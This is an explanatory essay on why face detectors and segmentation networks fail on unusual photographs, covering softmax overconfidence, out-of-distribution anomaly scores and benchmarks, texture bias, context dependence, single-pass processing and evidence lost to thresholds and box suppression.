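For each pixel, the network computes one number per category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

probability of category *k* = e^(*z*ₖ) / (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all categories *j*).

A network with only three categories, road, car and wall, might produce logits of 7, 3 and 2 for a pixel on a wooden crate. Their exponentials are about 1,097, 20 and 7, so the probability of "road" is 1,097 / 1,124, or 97.6 percent. The probabilities always add up to 100 percent, so the network has no output meaning that none of the labels fits. It could give all three about the same probability, but ordinary training never rewards that, because every training pixel has a correct label on the list.

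Logits of 2, −2 and −3 also give "road" a probability of 97.6 percent, since softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The lower logits may mean that the evidence for every category is weak, but the probabilities don't show it.

*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) shows a real street photograph in which a network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues examined the labels that two strong networks gave to unknown objects. Several times, both networks gave an object the label of a common category found nearby in the picture, such as wall, building or person, even though the object looked nothing like it. Other labels were reasonable guesses, such as "tent" for a parachute and "minibike" for Segways.

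### A missed face leaves no score to check

A segmentation network produces a probability for every pixel, including those on an object outside its label list, such as a crate in the road. If that probability is low, other software can treat the region as doubtful and, for example, slow the car down. When a face detector misses a face, it returns no box and so no low score to signal doubt, and the result looks the same as for a photograph with nobody in it.

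A developer can lower the threshold to recover some of the discarded candidates. WeaveFace, the small detector described earlier, scores 16,800 candidates in each picture, nearly all of them background. If a lower threshold lets through just one more background candidate in 10,000, that adds 1.7 false boxes per picture, or about 1,700 in 1,000 pictures, before non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. If each picture holds one face, and the detector misses only the one face in 1,000 that is atypical, the lower threshold recovers at most one face in exchange for all those false boxes. The rate of one in 10,000 is illustrative, but the trade-off is always poor when the missed faces are rare. Lowering the threshold also won't recover a missed face that scored close to zero.

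### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

Researchers have tried to measure uncertainty in segmentation networks by computing an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be high on objects outside the label list. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. The crate's score is 0.024, so it would be mistaken for ordinary road.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax discards their overall level:

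energy = −ln(sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all categories *j*).

The logits 7, 3 and 2 give an energy of −7.0, while 2, −2 and −3 give −2.0. Higher energy means the input is less familiar, so this score separates two cases that get the same softmax probabilities. It doesn't help if the crate produces a logit of 7 for "road".

A third approach compares the features that a network computes for each patch of a picture. A patch counts as unfamiliar if its features are far from all those in the training pictures, or if they are improbable under a model of the training features. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, estimate how probable the features *x* of a patch are under each known category and add up the results, weighted by how common each category is:

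p(*x*) = sum over all categories *k* of p(*x* | *k*) × P(*k*).

DOoD, a method by Galesso and colleagues, adds random noise to a patch's features, has a small network estimate that noise, and measures the angle between the estimated and actual noise. The network was trained only on features from pictures of known categories, so its estimates should be worse for unknown objects.

The last approach needs a network that proposes whole regions, each with a mask and a probability for every category. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) computes a pixel's score for a category by multiplying each region's mask value at that pixel by the region's probability for the category, then summing over all regions. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores needn't add up to 1. If a pixel has a mask value of only 0.05 in the road region and lies in no other mask, it scores at most 0.05 for "road" and about zero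 for everything else. *RbA* (2023) builds its anomaly score on the same idea and defines an unknown object as one that all the known classes reject.

### How to measure an anomaly score

Average precision (AP) is calculated here as it is for face boxes, but with pixels ranked by their anomaly score. A random ranking gets an AP about equal to the share of anomalous pixels, so the same AP can be poor on one test set and good on another.

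The other usual measure is the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall, or FPR95. Testers lower the threshold until the method catches 95 percent of the anomalous pixels, then measure the percentage of ordinary pixels it also flags. A lower FPR95 is better. FPR95 directly measures the false alarms that come with a cautious setting, whereas a method can have a high AP and still miss a few objects completely.

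### Unknown objects on roads

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is the main road benchmark made of real photographs. Its anomaly track has 100 pictures from the web with 26 kinds of object outside the Cityscapes categories, mostly animals and unusual vehicles. Its obstacle track has 327 pictures of roads in Switzerland and Germany where the researchers physically placed 31 kinds of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, rather than editing them into the pictures. Chan and colleagues keep the annotations private and score the results that other teams submit.

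| Method | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| UNO | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

*Percent. The first two rows are from Chan and colleagues in 2021, the others from Mu and colleagues in 2026.*

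About 14 percent of the scored pixels in the anomaly track are anomalous, so the softmax score of 28.0 percent is only twice what random ranking would achieve. Measuring disagreement among several networks did worse, at 17.7 percent. Adding a category for objects outside the label list scored 36.8 percent. The best method of 2021, maximized entropy, trained the network on additional pictures of such objects and pushed its label probabilities for them towards being equal.

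Scores have improved greatly since then. In September 2026, Delić and colleagues reported a new best result on the obstacle track. Part of their method uses SAM 3 to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and sets the anomaly score in those areas to the lowest value in the picture. This removes false alarms caused by things like a drawing on the road, but it would also erase a correct warning about a crate if SAM 3 included the crate in its road mask.

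When anomalies are rare, most flagged pixels can be false alarms even if the false-positive rate is low. To catch 95 percent of the anomalous pixels in the anomaly track, the softmax score flags 72 percent of the ordinary ones (its FPR95), and only about 18 percent of all flagged pixels are anomalous. In the obstacle track, its FPR95 is 16.6 percent, but obstacles take up so little of the road that fewer than 2 percent of flagged pixels belong to one. With LARAD, about 86 percent of flagged pixels are correct in the anomaly track and about 81 percent in the obstacle track.

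Every picture in the anomaly track contains an anomaly, while most pictures from a car's camera contain none. If LARAD wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of an ordinary picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, it would flag about 52,000 pixels, roughly the area of a square 230 pixels wide. The benchmark also excludes some things outside the label list from the scoring, such as mountains, water and street lights, but a car's software would have to deal with alarms on those too.

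Results are worse when measured by object instead of by pixel. At its best threshold, maximized entropy found 147 of the 262 anomalies with an overlap above one half and reported 421 false regions. Newer methods still show a gap between the two measures. Mask2Anomaly, for instance, has a pixel AP of 88.7 percent on the anomaly track, but *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) puts its average overlap with the anomalies at only 60.4 percent.

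Small objects were the most common misses in 2021, and many of the smallest obstacles had no pixels flagged. Results for maximized entropy also varied by type of object, with an AP of 92.2 percent on pictures with animals, 79.0 percent on those with vehicles such as rickshaws and jet skis, and 51.6 percent on those with other things such as cones and tents, though the last group had only 11 pictures. Jet skis and rickshaws share features with known vehicles, which may explain why vehicles were harder than animals.

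The road surface had an even larger effect. The same method scored 98.6 percent on gravel but 43.2 percent where the sun reflected off a wet road. Cracks and fallen leaves can cause false alarms as well. On extra pictures that don't count towards the main scores, the method's AP was 41.0 percent at night and 30.5 percent in snowstorms. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the established road benchmarks for testing too little of this variety.

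High scores on the benchmark don't show that a method can handle objects it wasn't trained on. The rules allow training on any object outside the 19 categories, so a network may have been trained on many pictures of animals before it is tested on the deer. LARAD also starts from DINOv2, an encoder trained on a very large collection of images, so the deer may not be out of distribution for the encoder even though it is outside the label list.

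Results on one collection also don't carry over reliably to another. PixOOD, one of the methods in Mu and colleagues' comparison, has an AP of 96.4 percent on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 pictures, but only 68.9 percent on the anomaly track, which was developed from that set. Researchers can tune a method to RoadAnomaly because its annotations are public, but nobody has shown that this caused the difference.

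### Real objects and pasted ones

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) introduced a two-part test on road scenes. In Fishyscapes Static, the unknown objects are cutouts pasted into street photographs, while Fishyscapes Lost & Found uses real photographs of objects lying on roads.

| Method | Pasted objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.2 | 46.0 |
| UNO | 95.8 | 74.8 |
| LARAD | 98.0 | 77.8 |

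*AP in percent, from Mu and colleagues.*

All three methods do much better on the pasted objects than on the real ones. A cutout can differ from its surroundings in sharpness, light and texture, and a network may detect that mismatch without recognising anything odd about the object. But the real objects are also very small, covering 0.13 percent of the picture on average in the part Chan and colleagues measured, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from pasting. To isolate the effect of pasting, researchers could photograph an object on a road, then paste the same object into a picture of the empty road at the same size and place.

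### Unknown objects in general scenes

Galesso and colleagues built ADE-OoD to test anomaly scores on scenes other than roads. It has 111 real photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, and the known categories are the 150 in ADE20K. The unknown objects include kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets. The team left out pictures with ambiguous objects, so the test has fewer unclear cases than everyday use. They also ran leading segmentation models on the chosen pictures and inspected the results, and this may have affected which pictures they kept.

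| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 18.2 | 86.5 |
| Energy score alone | 45.9 | 55.3 |
| Distance to the nearest training features (cDNP) | 62.4 | 39.2 |
| RbA | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| DOoD, combined with the energy score | 63.0 | 36.5 |

*Percent, from Galesso and colleagues.*

These 2024 results still appear to be the best published. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AP of 48.8 percent and an FPR95 of 69.4 percent for a method that needs no additional training. Mask2Anomaly does well on roads partly because it lowers the anomaly score of every background category except road, a rule that no longer helps in a living room or a park.

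RbA has the highest AP in the table but one of the worst false-positive rates. This can happen when a method misses whole objects. Suppose a test contains ten unknown objects of equal size, and a method ranks the pixels of nine of them above everything else. It mistakes the tenth for something familiar and scores its pixels no higher than the background. The AP is still about 90 percent. But catching 95 percent of the anomalous pixels requires a threshold low enough to include half of the tenth object, and about half of the background also scores above that threshold. This fits the paper's example pictures, where RbA's scores are smooth within objects but it sometimes misses an entire one.

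Even DOoD's lower false-positive rate would produce many false warnings. In a picture of one million pixels, 10 percent of them anomalous, catching 95,000 anomalous pixels would mean flagging about 328,000 ordinary ones. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged pixels would be anomalous, so a person who has to check the warnings would soon stop looking at them.

With only 111 pictures, the small differences in AP are uncertain. Galesso and colleagues drew ten random subsets, each with 90 percent of the pictures, and DOoD's AP varied with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. These subsets share most of their pictures, so this understates the uncertainty. For a simple average, the correct standard deviation would be three times as large, about 6 points, which is more than RbA's lead over DOoD. The difference between their false-positive rates is far too large to be due to chance.

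### Familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

None of these benchmarks tests models on photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements. Chan and colleagues count something as an anomaly only if it fits none of the known categories, and they explicitly exclude variations such as a car in a new colour. By the same rule, two overlapping people who look like one person are not an anomaly.

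Suppose a network labels every pixel of the two people "person" with a probability of 98 percent. The softmax-based anomaly score is then 0.02, which is appropriately low because every label is correct. The error occurs when an instance segmentation model groups the pixels into one body. High confidence in "person" is not evidence of how many people there are. The overlap measure in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* wouldn't expose the error either, because it is designed not to penalise a method for covering two neighbouring anomalies with a single region, since a car has to avoid both anyway.

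Feature-based scores might do better, because modern encoders include some of the surroundings in their description of each patch. But DOoD and SAFe both score each patch separately. Galesso and colleagues chose this on purpose. When they let the noise-estimating network use neighbouring patches, its AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 84.7 to 67.3 percent, apparently because it could fill in an unknown object from its surroundings. Judging by their design, these methods would probably score two entangled bodies as familiar if each patch looked like ordinary skin or clothing. No one seems to have tested them on a collection such as the Human Confusion Dataset.

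The closest work on roads concerns familiar objects in the wrong place. Mu and colleagues argue that existing methods rely too much on unusual texture and therefore overlook a traffic cone or bin standing in the driving lane. They made more than 6,000 training pictures by moving objects from the background of Cityscapes photographs onto the road. The argument is plausible, but LARAD's benchmark scores don't measure such cases separately. Even the obstacle track, which tests whether a model can detect something on the road, whatever it is, doesn't do so, because the obstacles Chan and colleagues chose all count as unknown objects too.

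A warning about merged bodies would have to come from the grouping step. Software could flag cases where a model produces conflicting masks for one person, as some models did on the Human Confusion Dataset. How useful this would be depends on how often the same models produce conflicting masks in ordinary crowds, which would trigger false alarms. Dayanandan and colleagues don't report that rate.

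## Five explanations of the failures and the experiments that test them

A detector may miss a face because it trained on too few similar ones, because it learned to depend on texture or surroundings, because it processes each picture only once, or because a fixed rule at the end discards a correct answer. Several of these can be true of the same photograph, but they call for different remedies, so it matters which ones the experiments support.

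### Rarity in the training data

Each training picture changes a network only slightly, so a one-in-a-million kind of photograph has almost no effect on what the network learns. If rarity causes the failures, accuracy should rise with the number of similar training pictures, and adding such pictures should fix the errors.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested the first prediction on CLIP models. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of thing, from 27 test collections and counted the training pictures that showed each one. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging network also found it. In ten CLIP models, trained on between 3 million and 400 million pictures, accuracy followed the logarithm of the count *n*:

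accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *n*.

If *b* is 10 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds 10 points. Adding another 10 points takes 9,000 more pictures.

A tagging network that often misses a rare animal would undercount it, and that alone could produce this trend. But the trend also appeared when Udandarao and colleagues counted by captions alone. It also remained when they removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million.

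They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for larger models, since each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because a wormsnake is also easy to confuse with other small snakes. The study covers naming, retrieving and generating pictures, so it doesn't show how well a model finds or outlines anything. Counting also works only for things with names, and captions seldom mention that a face is upside down or lit from below. Combinations of such conditions are even rarer. If one face in 1,000 is upside down, one in 1,000 is lit from below, and the two are independent, only one in a million is both. WIDER FACE, with 393,703 faces, would probably contain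 no such face.

A network might still improve on rare pictures simply by becoming better in general. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary test pictures with their accuracy on pictures from a different source. In many cases the results fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted pictures) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary pictures) + *b*.

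Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, a model with 90 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures gets 78 percent on the shifted ones, and a model with 95 percent gets 87 percent. On ImageNet-V2, a second test set whose makers closely followed the original ImageNet procedure, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation among 219 models.

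So general improvement carries over to some unfamiliar pictures, although a gap remains. But ImageNet-V2 is a mild change compared with a photograph of a gymnast in mid-somersault, and the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar pictures did not hold on some other collections. Models that recognised tumours with 95 percent accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals scored between about 50 percent, no better than guessing, and 95 percent on tissue from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can even reverse the relationship, so that the models with the best ordinary accuracy do worst on shifted pictures.

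The results for face detectors are also less regular. In bad weather, HR-ER beat two detectors that had beaten it on WIDER FACE, and MTCNN found more of the distinctive faces than RetinaFace did. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do better on unusual faces.

The second prediction, that adding similar training pictures helps, has held to varying degrees. Fine-tuning raised scores on newborns, and fine-tuning on animal faces helped detectors find illusory faces. But training on real night pictures recovered only about a fifth of the drop in performance on streets at night.

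### Texture instead of overall shape

A network could learn to recognise a cat by its fur without learning how its body is put together. Such a network should fail when a familiar object has an unfamiliar surface, such as a heavily tattooed face, and when an animal's coat matches the ground. It should have less trouble with a chair lying on its back, because turning a chair over hardly changes how the wood looks.

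The idea became popular through Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. "CNNs" are convolutional neural networks, which build up their description of a picture from small neighbouring patches. The team used software to repaint photographs of objects with the texture of something else, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories and asked people and four networks to name what they saw. Their measure was

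shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People chose the shape in 95.9 percent of the answers that matched either category. ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1 percent, and the other three networks in 17 to 43 percent.

The team then replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of random paintings and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose to 81 percent, so the preference for texture wasn't inherent in the network's design. When the team used ResNet-50 as the first stage of an object detector, training it on both ordinary and repainted pictures and then fine-tuning it on ordinary ones raised the detector's AP50 from 70.7 to 75.1 percent. With the network trained only on repainted pictures, which had the 81 percent shape bias, the detector scored 70.6 percent. A stronger preference for shape was therefore not enough to improve detection, and the gain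 may have come from more varied training pictures.

Later work found problems with the repainted pictures. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more space than the shape. When *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) faded the background to white, ResNet-50's preference for texture weakened in proportion. Many of the pictures are also hard to interpret. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues found that people agreed poorly about which texture a picture showed, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With all of ImageNet's labels to choose from, CNNs named the shape in only 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent, and the shape bias measure leaves out all their other answers.

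Researchers can also find out what a network depends on by removing one kind of information at a time. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues did this with 800 ordinary photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a paw. To reduce texture, they applied a smoothing filter that mostly keeps edges. Twenty people viewed the pictures, each shown for 200 milliseconds.

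| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

*Accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures, from Burgert and colleagues.*

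Disrupting local shape did by far the most damage, which suggests that the networks depend mainly on small shapes. But the comparison with texture is uneven because, by the team's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only 18 percent of the shape. A filter that left only 18 percent of the texture might have done much more harm. The table gives better evidence about training, because ResNet-50's design stayed the same while modern training more than doubled its score with local shape disrupted.

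Newer and larger models seem to use shape more. In a test designed by Kim and colleagues, which shows shape and texture in separate pictures, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models preferred shape. The test takes its shapes from some categories, such as clocks, and its textures from others, such as strawberries, so the choice of categories may affect the result. In a small experiment, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to a network's training also made it rely more on shape and less on texture. However, *BareBones* (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on shapes without any colour or texture and reports that their performance collapsed. Such shapes look very different from ordinary photographs, so the models may have failed partly because the images were unfamiliar.

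These experiments all concern naming what is in a picture. For segmentation, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 23 networks in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. They made one version of each picture by smoothing away texture while keeping edges, and another by dividing the picture into 32 irregular cells and filling each with a random piece of the same picture. The table shows Mask2Former, a segmentation model, with two different image encoders.

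| Pictures | Version | ResNet-101 encoder | Swin-B encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets (Cityscapes) | Original | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| | Mostly shape | 21.1 | 39.7 |
| | Mostly texture | 32.1 | 41.9 |
| Everyday scenes (ADE20K) | Original | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| | Mostly shape | 20.7 | 30.6 |
| | Mostly texture | 10.0 | 15.6 |

*Mean IoU in percent, from Heinert and colleagues.*

Both encoders did better with texture in street scenes and with shape in everyday scenes, so it makes little sense to call either design texture-biased in general. Swin-B, a vision transformer, gained much more from shape than ResNet-101, a CNN, but the two encoders may also differ in size and training. The "mostly texture" pictures also contain some shape, because each cell covers about 3 percent of the picture on average, enough to contain a whole distant pedestrian.

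Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, came closer to testing familiar objects with strange surfaces. They repainted only the area inside each object's outline in COCO photographs and ran 68 ready-made models on the results. Three instance segmentation designs (YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2) were significantly more robust to the new textures than the others. Deeper networks also did better, while different pretraining made little difference. Texture therefore matters for outlining objects too, but how much depends on the design. Because the repainting is artificial, the result only indirectly supports the explanation for real cases such as a bronze horse or an unusual dress.

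SAM may instead favour overall shape, as *TextureSAM* (2025) argues, because its encoder is a vision transformer. The architecture alone is weak evidence for this, since the ViT in Burgert and colleagues' table responds much like ResNet-50 with modern training. A preference for shape wouldn't protect SAM from camouflage, because little of an object's outline is visible where its colour matches the background.

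The results on unusual poses also count against texture as a general explanation. Turning an object leaves most of its surface unchanged, yet image networks made many more errors on rotated objects.

### Dependence on surroundings

Fish usually appear in water and faces usually appear above shoulders, so a network can often improve its predictions by using an object's surroundings. This helped WeaveFace detect small faces. But relying on surroundings should cause errors when a familiar object appears in an unusual place.

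Unusual surroundings should matter most for objects that are already hard to see. Suppose the pixels of a small, blurred person favour "person" by 20 to 1, while the surroundings count against it by 50 to 1 because the training pictures showed no people in such places. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and the starting odds are even, the combined odds are 20 to 50, a probability of 29 percent, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the person. If the person is large and sharp and the pixels favour "person" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent.

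The differences between rooms in ObjectNet are inconclusive, because chance could explain most of them. Miller, Taori and colleagues ran another test, comparing classifiers on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at the sites used for training and at new sites. The relationship between accuracy at the training sites and accuracy at the new sites was weaker than the equivalent relationship in most other collections. For networks trained only on these pictures, a line relating the two accuracies explained 54 percent of the variation, compared with 88 percent for networks first trained on ImageNet.

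The wildlife result fits the idea that some networks learn the background at each camera, but it can't isolate that cause because a new site also has different light and camera angles, and perhaps animals at different distances. Theodoridis and colleagues included a better control, a version of COCO with repainted backgrounds and unchanged objects.

In *Out-of-distribution sky color and image segmentation*, Stanislav Fort (2021) informally tested a friend's suggestion that a green sky would confuse a neural network. He cut the sky out of a photograph of a car park, recoloured it green, purple and yellow, and ran Mask R-CNN, an instance segmentation model, on the altered images. The masks of the cars didn't noticeably change. He did the same with a film poster in which sky surrounds a crouching astronaut. The model still outlined the astronaut well, with 99 percent confidence on both the green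 and the blue version.

The sky did affect the model's confidence in another detection, a horse in part of the astronaut and his bag. Its confidence was 47 percent under the green sky and 22 percent under the blue one, so a threshold of 50 percent would exclude the horse in both cases.

Fort showed that a strange sky colour doesn't always stop a model from finding people and cars. He used only a handful of pictures and gave no IoU scores. Most of the people and cars were large and clear, and context should matter least for such objects, but the model also found four fairly small people in an orange landscape in a still from a television series. A green sky also changes the context only modestly, since the sky is still above the ground and the cars are still in a car park. A stronger test would be to photograph the same person at the same size in an office, up a tree and under water, and compare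 the detector's scores.

### Only one pass through the network

Most image networks process a picture in a single pass through their layers. In the brain, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, so a first impression can change. A recurrent network can imitate this by feeding its result back in and processing the picture again. If the failures come from using only a single pass, extra passes should help much more on confusing photographs than on ordinary ones.

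The best evidence for the feedback explanation comes from human timing. People's advantage over image networks on objects in unusual poses almost disappeared when they saw the pictures for only 40 milliseconds. People also describe correcting a first impression when they look at tangled bodies. But more time also lets people move their eyes or consider other names for the object, so timing alone doesn't show that feedback inside the visual system is responsible for their advantage.

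Burgert and colleagues also limited people's processing by showing a noise pattern after each picture. When local shape was disrupted, CLIP kept 75.8 percent of its accuracy and people kept 76.3 percent, so a network without feedback can match people who have little time to use feedback. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same layers and also make one pass, but one kept 27.6 percent of its accuracy and the other kept 61.8 percent. Better training can therefore remove much of a failure that might look like a limit of single-pass processing.

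Some existing detectors already repeat part of their work. Cascade Mask R-CNN, for example, refines its boxes several times, but it wasn't among the three most robust designs in Theodoridis and colleagues' comparison. Refining boxes may be the wrong step to repeat, since it improves where a box goes, while the usual problem is that the network doesn't recognise what is in it. Running RetinaFace on rotated copies of a picture recovered most of the newborns it had missed, but none of the passes used the result of an earlier one.

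The distinction between one pass and several is also less sharp than it sounds. A recurrent network computes

*h*₁ = *f*(*x*, *h*₀), *h*₂ = *f*(*x*, *h*₁), *h*₃ = *f*(*x*, *h*₂), …

where *x* is the picture and *h* is the network's current description of it. If it always stops after eight steps, a single-pass network with eight copies of the same layers would give exactly the same answer. What recurrence adds is the option to spend more steps on a difficult picture, and reuse of the same layers, which needs fewer parameters.

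The timing experiments compare people with networks, so they can't show what recurrence would do for a detector. A direct test would be to train a recurrent detector and record its answers after one, two, four and eight steps, on pictures of two friends standing apart and of the same friends with their faces overlapping. The test would also need a single-pass detector with as many layers as the recurrent one applies over all its steps. If extra steps helped mainly with the overlapping faces, and the deeper single-pass detector did no better than an ordinary one, the results would support the explanation.

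### Evidence lost in the final steps

Thresholds, box suppression and fixed label lists can all discard evidence that a network has computed. If one of these steps causes a failure, the discarded evidence should still be visible in the scores computed before that step.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined how two standard object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, lost the objects they missed. The detectors had missed 28.8 and 32.7 percent, respectively, of the objects in a set of COCO pictures. For each missed object, the researchers looked for an adjusted box with an IoU of at least 0.5. If such a box scored at least 0.3 for the right category, suppression must have removed it. If it reached 0.3 only for a wrong category, the detector had confused two kinds of object. If it reached 0.3 for no category, the detector had treated the object as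 background. When no adjusted box fitted, they checked whether an earlier candidate had fitted before the network moved it. They repeated the analysis on ExDark, a set of web photographs taken in low light.

| Where the object was lost | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, RetinaNet | Dark, Faster R-CNN | Dark, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted | 20.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Network moved a good box away | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0 |
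| Treated as background | 58.2 | 77.9 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| Confused with another category | 12.2 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| Correct box suppressed | 7.1 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

*Percentage of missed objects, from Miller, Moghadam and colleagues.*

Suppression clearly removes some objects that the detector had found, but not most of them. The detectors missed about 30 percent of all objects, and suppression accounted for about 2 percentage points of that in COCO and 4 in the dark pictures. The share could be much higher in a set of pictures designed to show overlapping people, which neither of these was.

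The largest group, objects treated as background, could support either side, because the table doesn't separate scores just below the threshold from scores near zero. The team suggests using Faster R-CNN's first stage as a warning, because it proposed a region for every object that the second stage treated as background. But that result follows largely from how the team defined the group, since an object with no fitting region went into the table's first row instead. Faster R-CNN also proposes 1,000 regions per picture, so one region in the right place is weak evidence that the first stage detected the object.

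In pictures of books, bottles and cups that a person turned to unusual angles in front of a robot, confusion with another category became the most common cause of misses. Its share of misses was 44 points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 55 points higher for RetinaNet. The team attributes this to a lack of such views in the training data, but didn't test that explanation by adding them. A face detector usually has only one category, so a similar problem would make it treat a face as background.

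The same inspection would work on face detectors with small changes. A researcher would save every candidate's box and score before thresholding and suppression, then find the best-scoring candidate with an IoU above 0.5 for each missed face. If that score is above the threshold, suppression removed the face. If it is below, the researcher would compare it with scores from similar photographs without faces. For example, if a missed face scored 0.3 and only two in a million background candidates score that high, the threshold discarded strong evidence of a face. If one in 50 does, lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

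Some results suggest that thresholds often don't cause the failures. Even at a threshold of 5 percent, RetinaFace missed newborns that it found once the pictures were rotated, so the pixels contained the information needed, but it had little effect on the scores. Lower thresholds also didn't help Krútilová's two detectors find two-tone faces.

In segmentation, the rules for what to outline and how to name it matter more. Much of SAM 3's error on everyday scenes came from wrong or merely different category names. SAM-Adapter's gain on shadows came partly from learning which region to outline. A fixed label list forces a model to misname any object that isn't on the list.

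### Which explanation fits which photograph

For each kind of photograph, the table lists the explanations that have at least some support. "Classification only" means the evidence comes from models that classify objects, so the explanation still needs to be tested on face detection or segmentation.

| Photograph | Supported explanations | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Forced perspective | None yet; context and rarity are plausible | Geometry, without a controlled test |
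| Overlapping people | Box suppression | Object detection and arithmetic; not measured on overlapping faces |
| | Single pass | People's reports of correcting themselves; no test on a recurrent model |
| Rare facial appearance | Rarity, weakly | Face detection, but with no matched ordinary portraits |
| Faces at unusual angles | Rarity of the orientation | Face detection on rotated copies of the same pictures |
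| Objects in unusual poses | Rarity | Object detection, as an untested inference |
| | Single pass | Classification only, from timed human viewing |
| Dim light | Rarity, for part of the loss | Segmentation of night streets |
| | Box suppression, for a small part | Object detection |
| Harsh light from below or the side | None yet; rarity is plausible | Simulated faces and two-tone pictures |
| Camouflage | Output design, in choosing what to outline | Segmentation with and without boxes |
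| | Texture | Plausible, but not tested separately on camouflage |
| Familiar object with a strange surface | Texture | Instance segmentation, on artificially repainted objects |
| Familiar object in a strange place | Context | Classification only; Fort's few segmentation examples point the other way |
| Rarely photographed kind of object | Rarity | Classification only, for the link with training counts |
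| Object outside the label list | Output design | Segmentation of roads and general scenes |

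## Do the failures show that the models lack understanding?

From SAM's bad outlines of overlapping people, Borji concluded that the model "lacks a profound understanding of real-world physical relationships". He doesn't spell out his reasoning, but it probably runs like this:

1. Vision models fail on these photographs.
2. People interpret the same photographs correctly.
3. The best explanation is that the models don't represent objects, depth and occlusion (one object hiding part of another).

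If all three are true, learned recognition matches patterns without understanding scenes. "Understanding" here has a testable meaning, separate from consciousness. For example, a network represents depth if its internal numbers contain information about what is nearer to the camera and its answers depend on that information.

Some critics also claim that more training data can't fix the problem. That claim needs separate evidence, because a network that doesn't represent depth now might learn to with better training.

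### Failures differ between models

The models rarely all fail on the same photograph. S3FD found 91 percent of the distinctive faces, while RetinaFace found only 65 percent. On 18 percent of the pictures in the Human Confusion Dataset, the best segmentation model failed but another model succeeded. If one learned model avoids a failure, learning itself can't be the cause, although the successful model may have been lucky.

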